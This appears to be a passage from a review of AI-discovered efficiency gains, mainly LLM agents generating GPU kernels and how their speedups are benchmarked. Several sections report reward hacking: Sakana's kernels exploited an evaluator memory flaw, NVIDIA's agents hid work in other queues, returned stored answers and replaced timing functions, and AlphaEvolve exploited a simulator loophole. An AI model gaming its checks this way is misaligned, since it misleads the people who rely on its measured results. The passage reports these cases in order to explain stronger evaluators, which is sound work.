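The AI company's engineers had already found the zigzag, and their code was about 28 times as fast as DeepSeek's. Cheng and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models had been exposed to this private code. But sports leagues use the same order in "snake" drafts, so the models could have been exposed to the idea elsewhere. The search's own contribution was to apply the zigzag at more stages of the program and streamline the rest.

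The speedup also applies only to the balancer. All the programs in the table had the same balance, 0.66, which means the average GPU had 66% as much work as the busiest one. If a company rebalances every ten minutes, cutting the time from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds saves about 0.003% of the running time. A fast balancer helps much more if it lets the company rebalance every few seconds. Cheng and colleagues tested the programs only in a 168-line simulator, so they did not measure how much faster a real model would run.

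Better balance could save far more, especially in training. *TopoEP* (2026) compares several training balancers in a test with 640 experts on 32 processors. Without balancing, the busiest processor had 8.39 times the average load. DeepSeek's method reduced this to 2.88 times, and TopoEP's reduced it to 1.30 with half as many extra copies of experts. If the busiest processor determines how long that part of the training step takes, it would run about 2.2 times as fast with TopoEP as with DeepSeek's method. *EasyBalance* (2026) found that in serving, the benefit of DeepSeek's balancer varies greatly with the type of task.

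### Later searches on the Berkeley problems

The Berkeley problems have become a benchmark for evolutionary search, so they offer some evidence on whether newer systems keep finding larger gains. For expert balancing, the benchmark combines balance and speed in a single score, on a different scale from the 0.66 above. The best human-written program scores 0.1265. In *Organon* (October 2026), programs from four search methods scored between 0.1456 and 0.1473. These scores are 15–16% higher than the human program's and differ from one another by only about 1%.

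In two sets of runs in *EvoX* (2026), a random search strategy matched or beat OpenEvolve and the two other systems from the Berkeley follow-up. A stronger language model may help more than the choice of search strategy. In *LEVI* (2026), all three runs without large models settled on DeepSeek's general approach and scored 57.2 on another scale. One run with the full system, costing at most 50 cents, found a different design that scored 60.0.

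The search seems to have reached a limit on the related problem of deciding which GPUs should hold which models. The best average score in the December 2025 study was 26.26, about 20% above the human result. Ten months later, all four methods in *Organon* scored 26.256. *EvoX* had reported an average of 27.67 for its own method, but *Organon* tested that method and found no such advantage.

Some of the benchmark's scores may be misleading. Cheng and colleagues argue that AI search suits this kind of research because the results are easy to check, for example by testing whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. But *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that the benchmark's test for scheduling database transactions does not check that every transaction has been scheduled, so a program can score well by leaving out part of the work.

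### Cache policies

AI systems have also searched for better ways to manage caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to remove. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design such policies for ordinary processors. In two days, AlphaEvolve found a policy that made processors 5.3% faster than the previous best policy on recorded Google workloads. On an older and heavily studied benchmark, the gain was only 0.9% after 18 days of searching.

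This is almost certainly the cache policy described in Google's May 2026 review. Gupta and colleagues measured both gains in a simulator, not on real chips. During the search, AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in the simulator, and the language models sometimes produced designs that violated hardware limits. People therefore had to check that the final designs were realistic.

Language models use a different kind of cache, which stores intermediate results for each token of a text so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find a rule for discarding the less useful results. The rule combines three signals of importance and keeps or drops tokens in blocks of 20. A smaller cache lets a GPU serve more users or longer texts, and it could also reduce the computing resources needed to produce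 answers during reinforcement learning.

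## Automatic generation of GPU kernels

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's kernel by changing only the rule that chooses its tile sizes. Other AI systems now write entire kernels from a few lines of code that define the calculation. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes one such system from Amazon. By November 2026, the system had produced correct kernels for all 235 problems in a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA. On the 209 problems in the public rankings, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline.

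Automatically generated kernels make AI training more efficient only when a company uses them in a training run. The best evidence of production use comes from Meta, whose KernelEvolve system writes kernels mainly for models that choose advertisements.

### From a reference program to a fast kernel

All these systems use much the same basic loop, which *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. One of its tasks involves Muon, an optimizer that transforms large matrices before updating a model's parameters. The task uses 32 matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, and each goes through five rounds of multiplication.

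The agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives a task description, the matrix sizes, a program that generates inputs, an empty function to fill in, and a reference implementation in PyTorch. The reference implementation gives the right answer but is slower than necessary, partly because it writes a new large matrix after every round.

The agent reads the reference and writes a candidate kernel in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. It compiles the candidate and submits it to an evaluator, which compares the kernel's outputs with the reference's and measures its running time. The agent can also run a profiler, which records how the kernel uses the chip and helps explain why it is slow. It then revises the code and repeats the process. Li and colleagues allow 350 turns, then keep the fastest candidate that passed every check.

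"Fastest" here means the highest geometric mean speedup over all the input sizes. If a kernel is twice as fast on one size and eight times as fast on another, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very large speedups. Qu and colleagues' 4.40x is also a geometric mean.

Evaluators let a kernel's output differ slightly from the reference, because rounding varies between kernels. One test in *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's paper on its own system, allowed a difference of 0.0001 plus 0.05% of the reference value. If the reference gives 2, the kernel may give anything from 1.9989 to 2.0011.

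Agents often gain speed by fusing operations, as compilers do. Meta's recommendation model Wukong calculates X(XᵀY) for two matrices X and Y, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. PyTorch's compiler uses one kernel for XᵀY and a second for the multiplication by X, so the chip writes XᵀY to slow memory and reads it back. At one size that Meta uses, XᵀY contains about 100,000 numbers per example, almost four times as many as X and Y together. KernelEvolve wrote a single kernel that keeps XᵀY in fast memory. This kernel ran two to four times as fast for models with up to 64 features, which includes most versions of Wukong in use. With many more features, the advantage disappears and Meta uses the two separate kernels.

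### Sampling, searching, training and teamwork

The simplest way to generate a kernel with a language model is to ask for many independently and keep the fastest correct one. If 5% of attempts are correct, 50 attempts will produce at least one correct kernel 92% of the time. But every attempt starts from scratch, so the model cannot repair a kernel that almost works or improve one that is already fast.

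Tree search builds on earlier attempts. Each kernel can be revised in several ways, as can each revision, and the search program decides which kernel to work on next. If it always chooses the fastest, it can get stuck, like an evolutionary search without variety. One common rule scores each kernel by its speed plus a bonus that shrinks as the program makes more attempts to improve that kernel. The program can then choose a slow kernel with few revisions over a fast one with many. Other systems use evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does, and Yu and colleagues mention one that also combines code from two parents.

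*KernelEvolve* tests both methods on six basic operations. For each one, the system made ten independent attempts, followed by 40 steps of tree search with feedback from earlier results. The best cosine kernel went from 2.8 to 3.05 times the speed of PyTorch's version. The best addition kernel improved from 0.64 to 0.70 times, so it was still slower than PyTorch's. Division stayed level with PyTorch throughout. The tree search had four times as many attempts as the independent sampling, so feedback may not account for all of these small gains. Simple operations like these also leave little room for improvement.

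Reinforcement learning trains the model itself, rewarding it for the measured speed of its correct kernels. Early in training, most kernels fail and score zero, so the model learns little. According to Yu and colleagues, AutoTriton addresses this by also rewarding the structure of the code. Kevin trains a model on sequences of revisions and gives early attempts some credit for later success. CUDA Agent, a larger project of this kind, produced kernels that ran faster than PyTorch's standard mode on 99% of the easiest tasks in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark.

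A model trained this way starts each new problem with better skills. But Qu and colleagues note that the strongest results on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA chips, have come from searches that use general-purpose models without updating their parameters. Progress in kernel writing therefore depends heavily on progress in AI models generally.

Teams of agents divide up the work. In STARK, the work passes through planning, coding and debugging. KernelFalcon uses a manager that splits a whole model into parts for other agents. In larger teams, many agents try different ideas for the same kernel and share the results through an archive. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Google's system for TPU kernels, which can work step by step with an engineer, run by itself, or explore many designs at once.

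### From KernelBench to SOL-ExecBench

Researchers at Stanford released KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, in February 2025. The problems have three levels: single operations, groups of operations that a kernel can fuse, and whole models. Clark reports in *Import AI 439* that the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 4% on the hardest tasks when measured against PyTorch's compiler. According to Qu and colleagues, the evaluation group METR also published a study of automatic kernel writing in February 2025, which left out tasks on which a model could cheat.

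Less than a year later, KernelEvolve had passed all 250 KernelBench problems. The two results are not directly comparable, because KernelEvolve searched through hundreds of candidates per kernel. To pass, a kernel also only had to be correct and faster than the PyTorch reference, which is easier than beating the compiler on the hardest tasks. But the number of KernelBench problems solved no longer distinguished the best systems.

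A speedup over PyTorch also gives no indication of how much faster a kernel could still become. NVIDIA's benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), therefore compares kernels with the limits of the hardware ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"). Its 235 problems come from 124 real AI models, and they include backward passes, the part of a training step that works out how to change the parameters. If b is the baseline's running time, k the new kernel's and s the shortest time that the hardware allows, the score is:

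score = (b − s) / ((k − s) + (b − s))

If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 40 microseconds scores 0.8, and only a kernel at the limit scores 1. Cutting the time from 40 to 30 microseconds makes the kernel a third faster but raises the score by only 0.09.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a team of agents on all 235 problems in April 2026 and announced a 38% speedup. Seven months later, Amazon's system reached 4.40 times the baseline speed. The averages cover different numbers of problems and may not use the same baseline, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

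Agents have also done well in a kernel-writing contest. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues' *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) describes the contest, which drew 245 submissions. Their team won one track for fully automatic entries and came third in another. It also came second in the "agent-assisted" category, which was meant for people working with agents, although no human had written or edited any of its kernel code. The team used ordinary coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

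It is less clear whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. In *KernelArc* (2026), a single agent got stuck at a score of 0.44 on an NVIDIA problem, while a team reached 0.55 and beat the baseline. But the test covered only one problem from each of the benchmark's four collections. Qu and colleagues cite JustGoal, a project in which one agent, given only a goal, beat open-source libraries on most of the operations it tried.

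Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a GPU kernel for a related benchmark, KernelBench-Mega, that generated text 18.71 times as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline, according to Clark in *Import AI 464*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he cites the benchmark's official leaderboard. Every kernel launch adds a short delay, and Fable's "megakernel" does all the work for each new token in one launch, while the other high-scoring entries needed between 4 and 14.

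| Model | Speedup over the PyTorch baseline |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 18.71x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4x |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.14x |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.34x |

Fable's program is 30% faster than the one from Claude Opus 4.8, so an older model had already achieved most of the 18.71x speedup. The task is also inference, and a megakernel would help less in training because a training step processes thousands of tokens at once, so launch delays take up a much smaller share of its time.

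### How CompoundingKernel works

Every agent in CompoundingKernel runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that Amazon used without further training. For each problem, the system receives the PyTorch definition, the input sizes and the number formats. It receives no reference kernels, and the agents never see their official scores. Qu and colleagues call this starting "from zero", which is true only of the search, because the model had learned from public code and the agents could use the web and read parts of NVIDIA's CUTLASS kernel library.

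Each problem has one controller agent and an archive of every correct kernel found so far. The controller picks a kernel from the archive, or asks for a new design, and writes an instruction for a child agent. The child changes the code, compiles it and times it on one of Amazon's B200 GPUs. A separate program checks the kernel's outputs and, if they are correct, adds the kernel to the archive. The child then stops, and the controller starts a new one in its place. Many children can work on the same problem at once. The agents have no memory other than the archive, so engineers can stop and restart them without losing progress.

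Because the archive keeps slow kernels as well as fast ones, the controller can pursue a design that does badly at first. On one problem, a language model layer in 4-bit arithmetic, the parent kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline by Amazon's own timing when the controller requested a new attention method suited to Blackwell chips. The first attempt reached only 1.52x. The next child addressed the diagnosed cause, a shortage of registers (the chip's fastest storage), and reached 7.10x. A third child added the new attention code to the best kernel at that point, raising its speedup from 12.93x to 13.97x. Later revisions reached 27.36x.

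The detour may not have been essential, however. The best kernel that did not descend from the 1.52x version reached 24.87x, only 9% below the overall best, even though just 7% of the correct kernels came from outside that line. More attempts on the older design might have matched the best result.

CompoundingKernel ranked first on all three of the benchmark's public leaderboards on November 11, 2026. The table compares its average speedups with those a kernel would reach at the hardware limit.

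| Collection | Problems | CompoundingKernel | Perfect kernel | Greatest further speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.04x | about 10x | about 2.5x |
| Fused operations | 82 | 3.62x | about 10x | about 2.8x |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 9.19x | about 38x | about 4.1x |

Single operations can be sped up at most another 2.5-fold on the same chip and the same problems, so no future system can repeat the 4.40x gain there. New chips make some further gains possible. Blackwell added special instructions for multiplying matrices and moving data, and Qu and colleagues note that most fused and low-precision operations still have no library kernel that uses them. Part of the 4.40x gain therefore comes from writing kernels that use new hardware features, which AI systems can now do much sooner than engineers could by hand.

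The kernels are furthest from the limit on full model layers and plain matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA's libraries already handle many matrix multiplications well, so large speedups there are harder to find. Of the 209 kernels, 21 were less than 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, and two were slower. One of those two ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed, after reviewers rejected a version that relied on an existing library.

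People approved changes to the system, decided which kernels to submit, and assigned more agents to problems where Amazon was close to first place. The agents searched for kernels themselves, and 98.4% of the candidates they tested were correct.

### Why more agents did not mean more tests

CompoundingKernel ran more than a thousand agents at once, but early in the project they spent much of their time waiting for GPUs. Each agent had to lock a GPU before using it, because two kernels running on the same GPU would disturb each other's timings. Every GPU was locked, with about five requests waiting for each, yet the GPUs were only about 13% busy. This was because agents kept their locks while CPUs compiled the code and while a command window took 12 to 15 seconds to open.

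Amazon moved compilation outside the lock and removed other delays. The number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold on the same GPUs, while the time that each successful kernel occupied a lock fell by 71%. If each test locks a GPU for 100 seconds, the GPU can test 36 kernels an hour, however many agents are waiting. Cutting the lock to 29 seconds raises that to 124 kernels, or 3.4 times as many. This is close to the measured rise, as expected if access to GPUs had been the limit.

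Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does. They have not tested this directly by varying the number of agents, and the system also improved in other ways between the two measurements. A separate experiment, which compared the controller agent with a fixed tree-search rule, gives the conclusion some support. With 24 hours per problem for each method, the controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Its advantage came from starting a new child whenever one finished, while the tree search waited for a whole batch.

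In the feedback loop, a better language model would not necessarily speed up the search for kernels in proportion, because every candidate still has to compile and run on a real chip. Buying more GPUs would help, but they would then be unavailable for other work.

Testing more kernels also brings diminishing gains. The first 2% of CompoundingKernel's candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in score, so testing several times as many kernels an hour mostly brings the same improvements sooner. The other 98% of candidates improved Amazon's ranking more than the speed of its kernels.

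Google's DuoDiscover, from October 2026, instead reduces the number of slow tests. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026), which adapts the system to chip design, describes an orchestrator agent that assigns goals to worker agents. The workers write quick tests, called yardsticks, and submit only promising candidates for the full test. If a full test takes ten minutes and a yardstick takes ten seconds, fully testing 100 candidates takes almost 17 hours. Screening them with the yardstick and fully testing only the best ten takes about two hours.

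The saving depends on a good screening test, since a bad one may reject the best candidate. The chip-design version therefore reruns the screening test on each design that gets the full test and records how well the two results agree. Screening is even more valuable in chip design, because a full test takes more than a day. According to Qu and colleagues, Google has also run DuoDiscover on all 235 problems in NVIDIA's benchmark and on problems for TPUs.

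### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's advertising system often uses more than 1,500 models to choose which ads to show. They run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, CPUs and Meta's own MTIA accelerators. A kernel for one type of chip may run badly or not at all on another, and the *KernelEvolve* paper estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one for a new platform. The hardware changes every 12 to 18 months, and Meta built KernelEvolve because its engineers could not keep up.

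KernelEvolve uses several language models, including Claude, GPT and Meta's own. None of them had learned to program Meta's MTIA chips, whose documentation is private, so the system looks up the relevant parts of the manuals and adds them to the prompt. It then searches through hundreds of candidate kernels. This process has cut development time from weeks of expert work to hours.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an article on the company's engineering blog, gives two production results. The inference throughput of Andromeda, an ads model, rose by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs, which means at least 37.5% less computing time per request. The training throughput of another ads model rose by more than 25% on MTIA chips, which means at least 20% less time to train on the same data. Like Klarna's doubling, these figures apply to whole models, so they are much stronger evidence of savings than one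 kernel's speedup. However, Meta chose which models to report and gives no average for all its models.

Even a kernel of ordinary speed can prevent delays if the accelerator would otherwise have no kernel for that operation. Meta's ads models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, such as sorting a person's age into a range. If even one of them lacks a kernel, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate machines. In one production model, doing so raised the time within which 99% of requests finish from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

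The speedups vary greatly by chip. The table gives the results for a convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring items in a sequence, at a size Meta uses in production. The workaround in the last column treats the sequence as an image so PyTorch can use a faster library kernel.

| Chip | Speedup over PyTorch's direct method | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |
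| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |

KernelEvolve achieved its largest speedups on Meta's own chip, for which people had written the least software. On the AMD MI350, most of the apparent speedup came from comparing the generated kernel with a slow baseline. A programmer who knew the workaround for that baseline would have gained only 6% from the generated kernel.

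The kernel also works best for the sizes that Meta asked KernelEvolve to optimize. At one very different size, it took more than twice as long as the workaround. Meta therefore keeps the library version and uses it whenever it is faster.

Most of the gains Meta reports are in inference. The results in the table use 16-bit numbers, the format for serving this model. In the 32-bit format used for training, the speedup over the workaround on the H100 falls from 1.62x to 1.30x. The individual kernels in the *KernelEvolve* paper are 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch baselines, and many of them prepare data or rank ads in response to a user's request. The 17x speedup, however, applies only to training, because it is for the backward pass of a normalization operation on MTIA.

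KernelEvolve also has a feedback loop. It saves successful techniques for later searches, including those of other engineers, whereas CompoundingKernel uses each archive for only one problem. Meta uses records of its searches to train smaller models to write kernels. It argues that better models will write better kernels, which will provide better training data. Meta gives no figures for this effect, so the gain from each round cannot be estimated. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, requiring agents to read a collection of technical notes made no measurable difference to their kernels, so saved techniques will not always help.

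### Agent-written kernels in language-model training

Neither of Meta's production results is for a language model. *KernelEvolve* reports a 4.6-fold speedup for attention in Llama 3.1, one of Meta's language models, but that was for inference. In its article, Meta does not disclose whether it uses agent-written kernels to train its language models.

Amazon has not yet measured what CompoundingKernel's kernels would save inside a complete model. Qu and colleagues plan to try them first in software that serves models to users. They expect smaller gains than in the benchmark, because that software already uses well-tuned library kernels. Training software for large language models uses such kernels too, so the gains there may also be smaller.

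MaxKernel is more relevant to Gemini's training because it writes kernels for TPUs. Wang and colleagues tested it on 50 benchmark tasks and on operations from open-source models. Those tests do not show a saving for Gemini. Google's published figure for Gemini is still the 1% saving from AlphaEvolve's tiling rule.

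## How kernel speedups are measured and why some disappear

The same kernel can have a large speedup or almost none, depending on the baseline. Suppose an operation takes 400 microseconds in unoptimized PyTorch code, 180 with PyTorch's compiler, and 105 in the best expert-written library. An agent writes a kernel that takes 100 microseconds, and the rest of the training step takes 945.

| Code in use before | Time for the operation | Speedup | Cut in the whole training step |
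|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized PyTorch | 400 µs | 4x | 22% |
| PyTorch's compiler | 180 µs | 1.8x | 7% |
| Expert library | 105 µs | 1.05x | 0.5% |

All three speedups are correct, but a company gains only the kernel's speedup over the code it already runs. A company that uses the expert library gains half a percent from the "4x" kernel.

A kernel's measured speedup can vary enormously with the baseline. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026), Baidu's account of the MLSys 2026 kernel contest, reports a kernel that was 7,970 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. The same kernel was only 1.12 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for language-model inference.

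NVIDIA wrote the reference programs in *SOL-ExecBench* to be readable and portable rather than fast. The benchmark's scores use a stronger baseline that agents wrote using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Neither the reference programs nor the baseline come from a specialized library like FlashInfer, so the average speedup of 4.40x that Qu and colleagues report for Amazon's system is not a speedup over the best human code.

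### Inputs, rounding, timing and averages

Small inputs can exaggerate a speedup because starting a kernel takes time. If three kernels each need 5 microseconds to start and 1 to calculate, they take 18 in total. A single kernel that does all three calculations takes 8, a speedup of 2.25x. If the inputs are large enough that each calculation takes 1,000 microseconds, the same change saves only 10 microseconds out of 3,015. *Kevin* (2025), which used KernelBench to train a kernel-writing model, found that many of the benchmark's inputs were small enough for this to matter. Stanford later changed the input sizes, according to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.

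A generous error tolerance lets a kernel gain speed by calculating less precisely. An agent can convert 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, do the arithmetic faster, and convert the result back. For most of its problems, NVIDIA runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs to find the tolerance needed, then adds a 25% margin. A lower-precision kernel can still pass if its results stay within that limit.

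Data left in the chip's cache by one run can make the next run unrealistically fast, and changes in the chip's clock speed between runs can also distort timings. NVIDIA's evaluator holds the clock speed constant and clears the cache before every timed run. It does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, and repeats the procedure three times.

The choice of average can also change the result. Suppose a kernel cuts the time for a small input from 10 microseconds to 2 but leaves the time for a large one at 1,000. The MLSys contest scored kernels by averaging their speedups, which here gives 3x. But the total time falls only from 1,010 to 1,002 microseconds, a speedup of 1.01x. Shui and colleagues therefore compare average running times. Even this comparison is a good guide to savings only if the tests contain inputs in about the same proportions as real use.

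### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known speedup to disappear came from Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. On February 20, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) introduced a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and improved the results by evolutionary search. The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 KernelBench problems, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x on all 250. The project page also advertised speedups of up to 381x.

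Users on X tested the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains. One found a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found an error in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given very different results. Lange and colleagues generated no kernels for the backward pass, which training also requires, although news reports described the system as a way to speed up training.

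Within days, Sakana confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked a user called main_horse for testing the kernels, apologized, and promised a revised paper.

*Kevin* describes a flaw in KernelBench's evaluator, which ran the reference program immediately before the candidate. The candidate's output could then occupy the same memory as the reference's, with the right answer still in it. A candidate that calculated only a tenth of the output could pass the test because the other nine-tenths were already correct, and it looked much faster than it was. Programs that skipped work scored very well, so selecting for high scores was enough to find them. *Kevin* fixed the problem by running the candidate before the reference.

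Sakana made its evaluator stricter and revised its estimate. Chief executive David Ha now expected a gain of "10% to 100%" instead of 100x, according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted by the news aggregator Techmeme. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), followed in September 2025 and reports results from a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench problems. The average speedup was 3.13x on all the problems but only 1.49x on those without exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had false speedups of 50x to 120x.

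The paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and measures its running time in more than one way. It includes backward passes, where the system found smaller speedups than in forward passes. The best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's standard mode, so some of the speedups were real, but nearly all of the very large ones were artifacts of the evaluator.

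### Later exploits and stronger evaluators

Reward hacking continued after this flaw became known. When NVIDIA ran its own agents on SOL-ExecBench, its checks flagged 14.5% of the submissions, or about one in seven. The exploits fell into three groups:

- **Hidden work.** The kernel did its calculation where the timer could not measure it, for example in a separate queue on the GPU.
- **Stored answers.** The program calculated the result once, during the correctness check, and returned a saved copy in the timed runs.
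- **Tampering.** The program replaced the function that measured time, or used less precise arithmetic than the problem required.

NVIDIA added a defence against each exploit. The evaluator now looks for work in other queues, changes the inputs and their location in memory between runs, and checks that the timing functions are intact. A language model also reads the code for suspicious patterns. Because agents occasionally find new exploits, people review any program that NVIDIA might adopt as a baseline. The ban on extra queues also rules out some legitimate optimizations.

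A simpler safeguard is to compare the kernel's measured time with the chip's physical limits. If a kernel finishes in less time than the chip needs to load its inputs, something is wrong with the measurement or the kernel. Stanford's revised KernelBench includes guidance for ruling out such impossible claims.

Many incorrect kernels pass the tests without exploiting them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) shows a kernel that KernelBench accepted even though its parallel threads read one another's results incorrectly. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that a public system had accepted. At least one test failed for 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% were broken in ways that no choice of tolerance could excuse. Some worked at one input size but not another, and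 others returned a finite number where the correct answer was infinite or undefined.

Not all of these faults would matter in practice, since a company may use a kernel at only one size. But a kernel that hides infinite and undefined values is dangerous in training, because engineers rely on those values as a warning that a run has gone wrong. Without that warning, a costly run could continue with damaged parameters.

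### Generated kernels against production code

Alibaba compared LLM-generated kernels with the ones its own servers use. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a benchmark of 30 operations at 440 input sizes, built from records of the operations run on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators serving about 20 AI models. The benchmark weights each operation by the chip time it uses, so attention makes up 36% of the score and the top five operations make up 64%.

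Six coding agents wrote kernels for all 440 cases. The table gives their median speedups over two baselines, counting only correct kernels.

| Model | Correct | Speedup over PyTorch's compiler | Speedup over Alibaba's production kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 2.29x | 0.99x |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 3.06x | 0.85x |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 1.10x | 0.19x |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 0.94x | 0.33x |
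| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 0.63x | 0.12x |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 0.97x | 0.33x |

GPT-5.5's kernels were typically three times as fast as the compiler's but slower than Alibaba's production kernels. None of the six models beat the production kernels on the median operation. Some individual kernels may have been faster, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many.

Of the 2,640 attempts, 683 failed. In 365 of these, 232 of them from GLM-5.1, the code never compiled. Another 257 kernels ran but returned wrong numbers. The remaining 61 crashed or took too long.

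Even the correct results overstate how well some models write kernels, because agents could pass by calling PyTorch or the chip maker's library instead. Qwen3.7-Max was correct in 84.8% of cases, but on average its programs spent only 43.8% of their running time in kernels written in the required language.

Speed was the larger problem for the best models. GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted score, at 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows. The agents did much better on operations limited by memory than on those limited by arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a median of 21% of the hardware limit on memory-limited operations but less than 1% on arithmetic-limited ones. This is a bad sign for training, where large matrix multiplications are usually limited by arithmetic.

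However, Alibaba deliberately made the test hard. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language almost absent from their training data, for a non-NVIDIA chip and without web search. Yang and colleagues then built an agent with a library of example kernels and optimization notes. In a small follow-up study, its kernels outperformed the production versions of both attention operations. This suggests that the models had lacked specific knowledge more than programming ability.

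### What expert guidance adds

Baidu found a similar gap between guided and unguided agents in the MLSys contest. In its guided entries, agents wrote the code, while engineers collected good reference kernels, built the testing tools, and redirected the search when it stalled. Shui and colleagues also ran a fully automatic system on the same five operations. The table shows the speedups over FlashInfer.

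| Operation | With expert guidance | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68x | 14.54x |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 18.05x | 3.81x |
| Gated delta net, whole prompt | 13.70x | 1.03x |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 1.62x | 0.27x |
| Gated delta net, one token at a time | 1.12x | 0.83x |

Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the others, and a gated delta net replaces attention with a running summary of the text. The guided kernels were faster on all five operations, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25. On two operations, the agents working alone wrote kernels that were slower than the existing library's.

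The comparison does not isolate the value of the experts' advice, because the automatic system used different search software and tested candidates for only 10 to 40 rounds per operation. Kamahori and colleagues won the gated delta net track with a better automatic system. In their guided entry, their input to the agent was very light, mostly single-sentence directions such as to try a particular hardware feature.

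After the contest, Baidu discovered that the kernel behind the 18.05x result occasionally selects the wrong tokens. Baidu's usual test used only three random inputs per case. If a kernel fails on 1% of inputs, a test with three random inputs will miss the fault 97% of the time, and even one with 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Testing every candidate that thoroughly would slow the search too much, so Baidu recommends extra tests at the end for suspicious or important kernels. It kept a safer version of the 18.05x kernel as a fallback.

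D2K-Bench tests expert advice more cleanly by running each model with and without it under otherwise equal conditions. For 26 operations with fast expert-written kernels, Li and colleagues described the experts' designs in words, without showing the code. The descriptions covered the algorithm, data movement, and low-level techniques for the chip.

In the Muon optimizer, for example, the direct method uses each large matrix in ten multiplications, two per round. The experts combined several rounds into a smaller square matrix and applied it to the large one only twice, so their method needs four multiplications involving the large matrix. It gives the same answer except for rounding.

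The scores below are average speedups over the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each operation. A failed operation counts as 0.5 in the average.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Experts' own kernels | 2.33 | – |

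Guidance helped every model, and with it Claude Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts. But GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 15% faster than the experts' without guidance and 43% faster with it. The results from Alibaba and Baidu therefore seem to no longer apply to the best models, at least on operations like these. Astra's lead also shows that better general-purpose models write better kernels, which any feedback loop requires.

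An explanation of expert code helps an agent more than the code itself. *KLineage* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed optimizations from expert kernels one at a time and recorded the conditions under which each had worked. Agents given these records wrote kernels that were on average 1.12 times as fast as the chip makers' or libraries' versions. Agents given only the experts' source code copied individual techniques but missed how they fitted together, and their kernels were up to 105 times slower.

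### The hardware limit

The hardware limit in SOL-ExecBench is the longer of an operation's arithmetic time and its data transfer time. NVIDIA's software calculates both from the reference program, assuming that intermediate results stay on the chip. Real kernels may be unable to reach this limit, for instance because a chip slows down when it gets hot.

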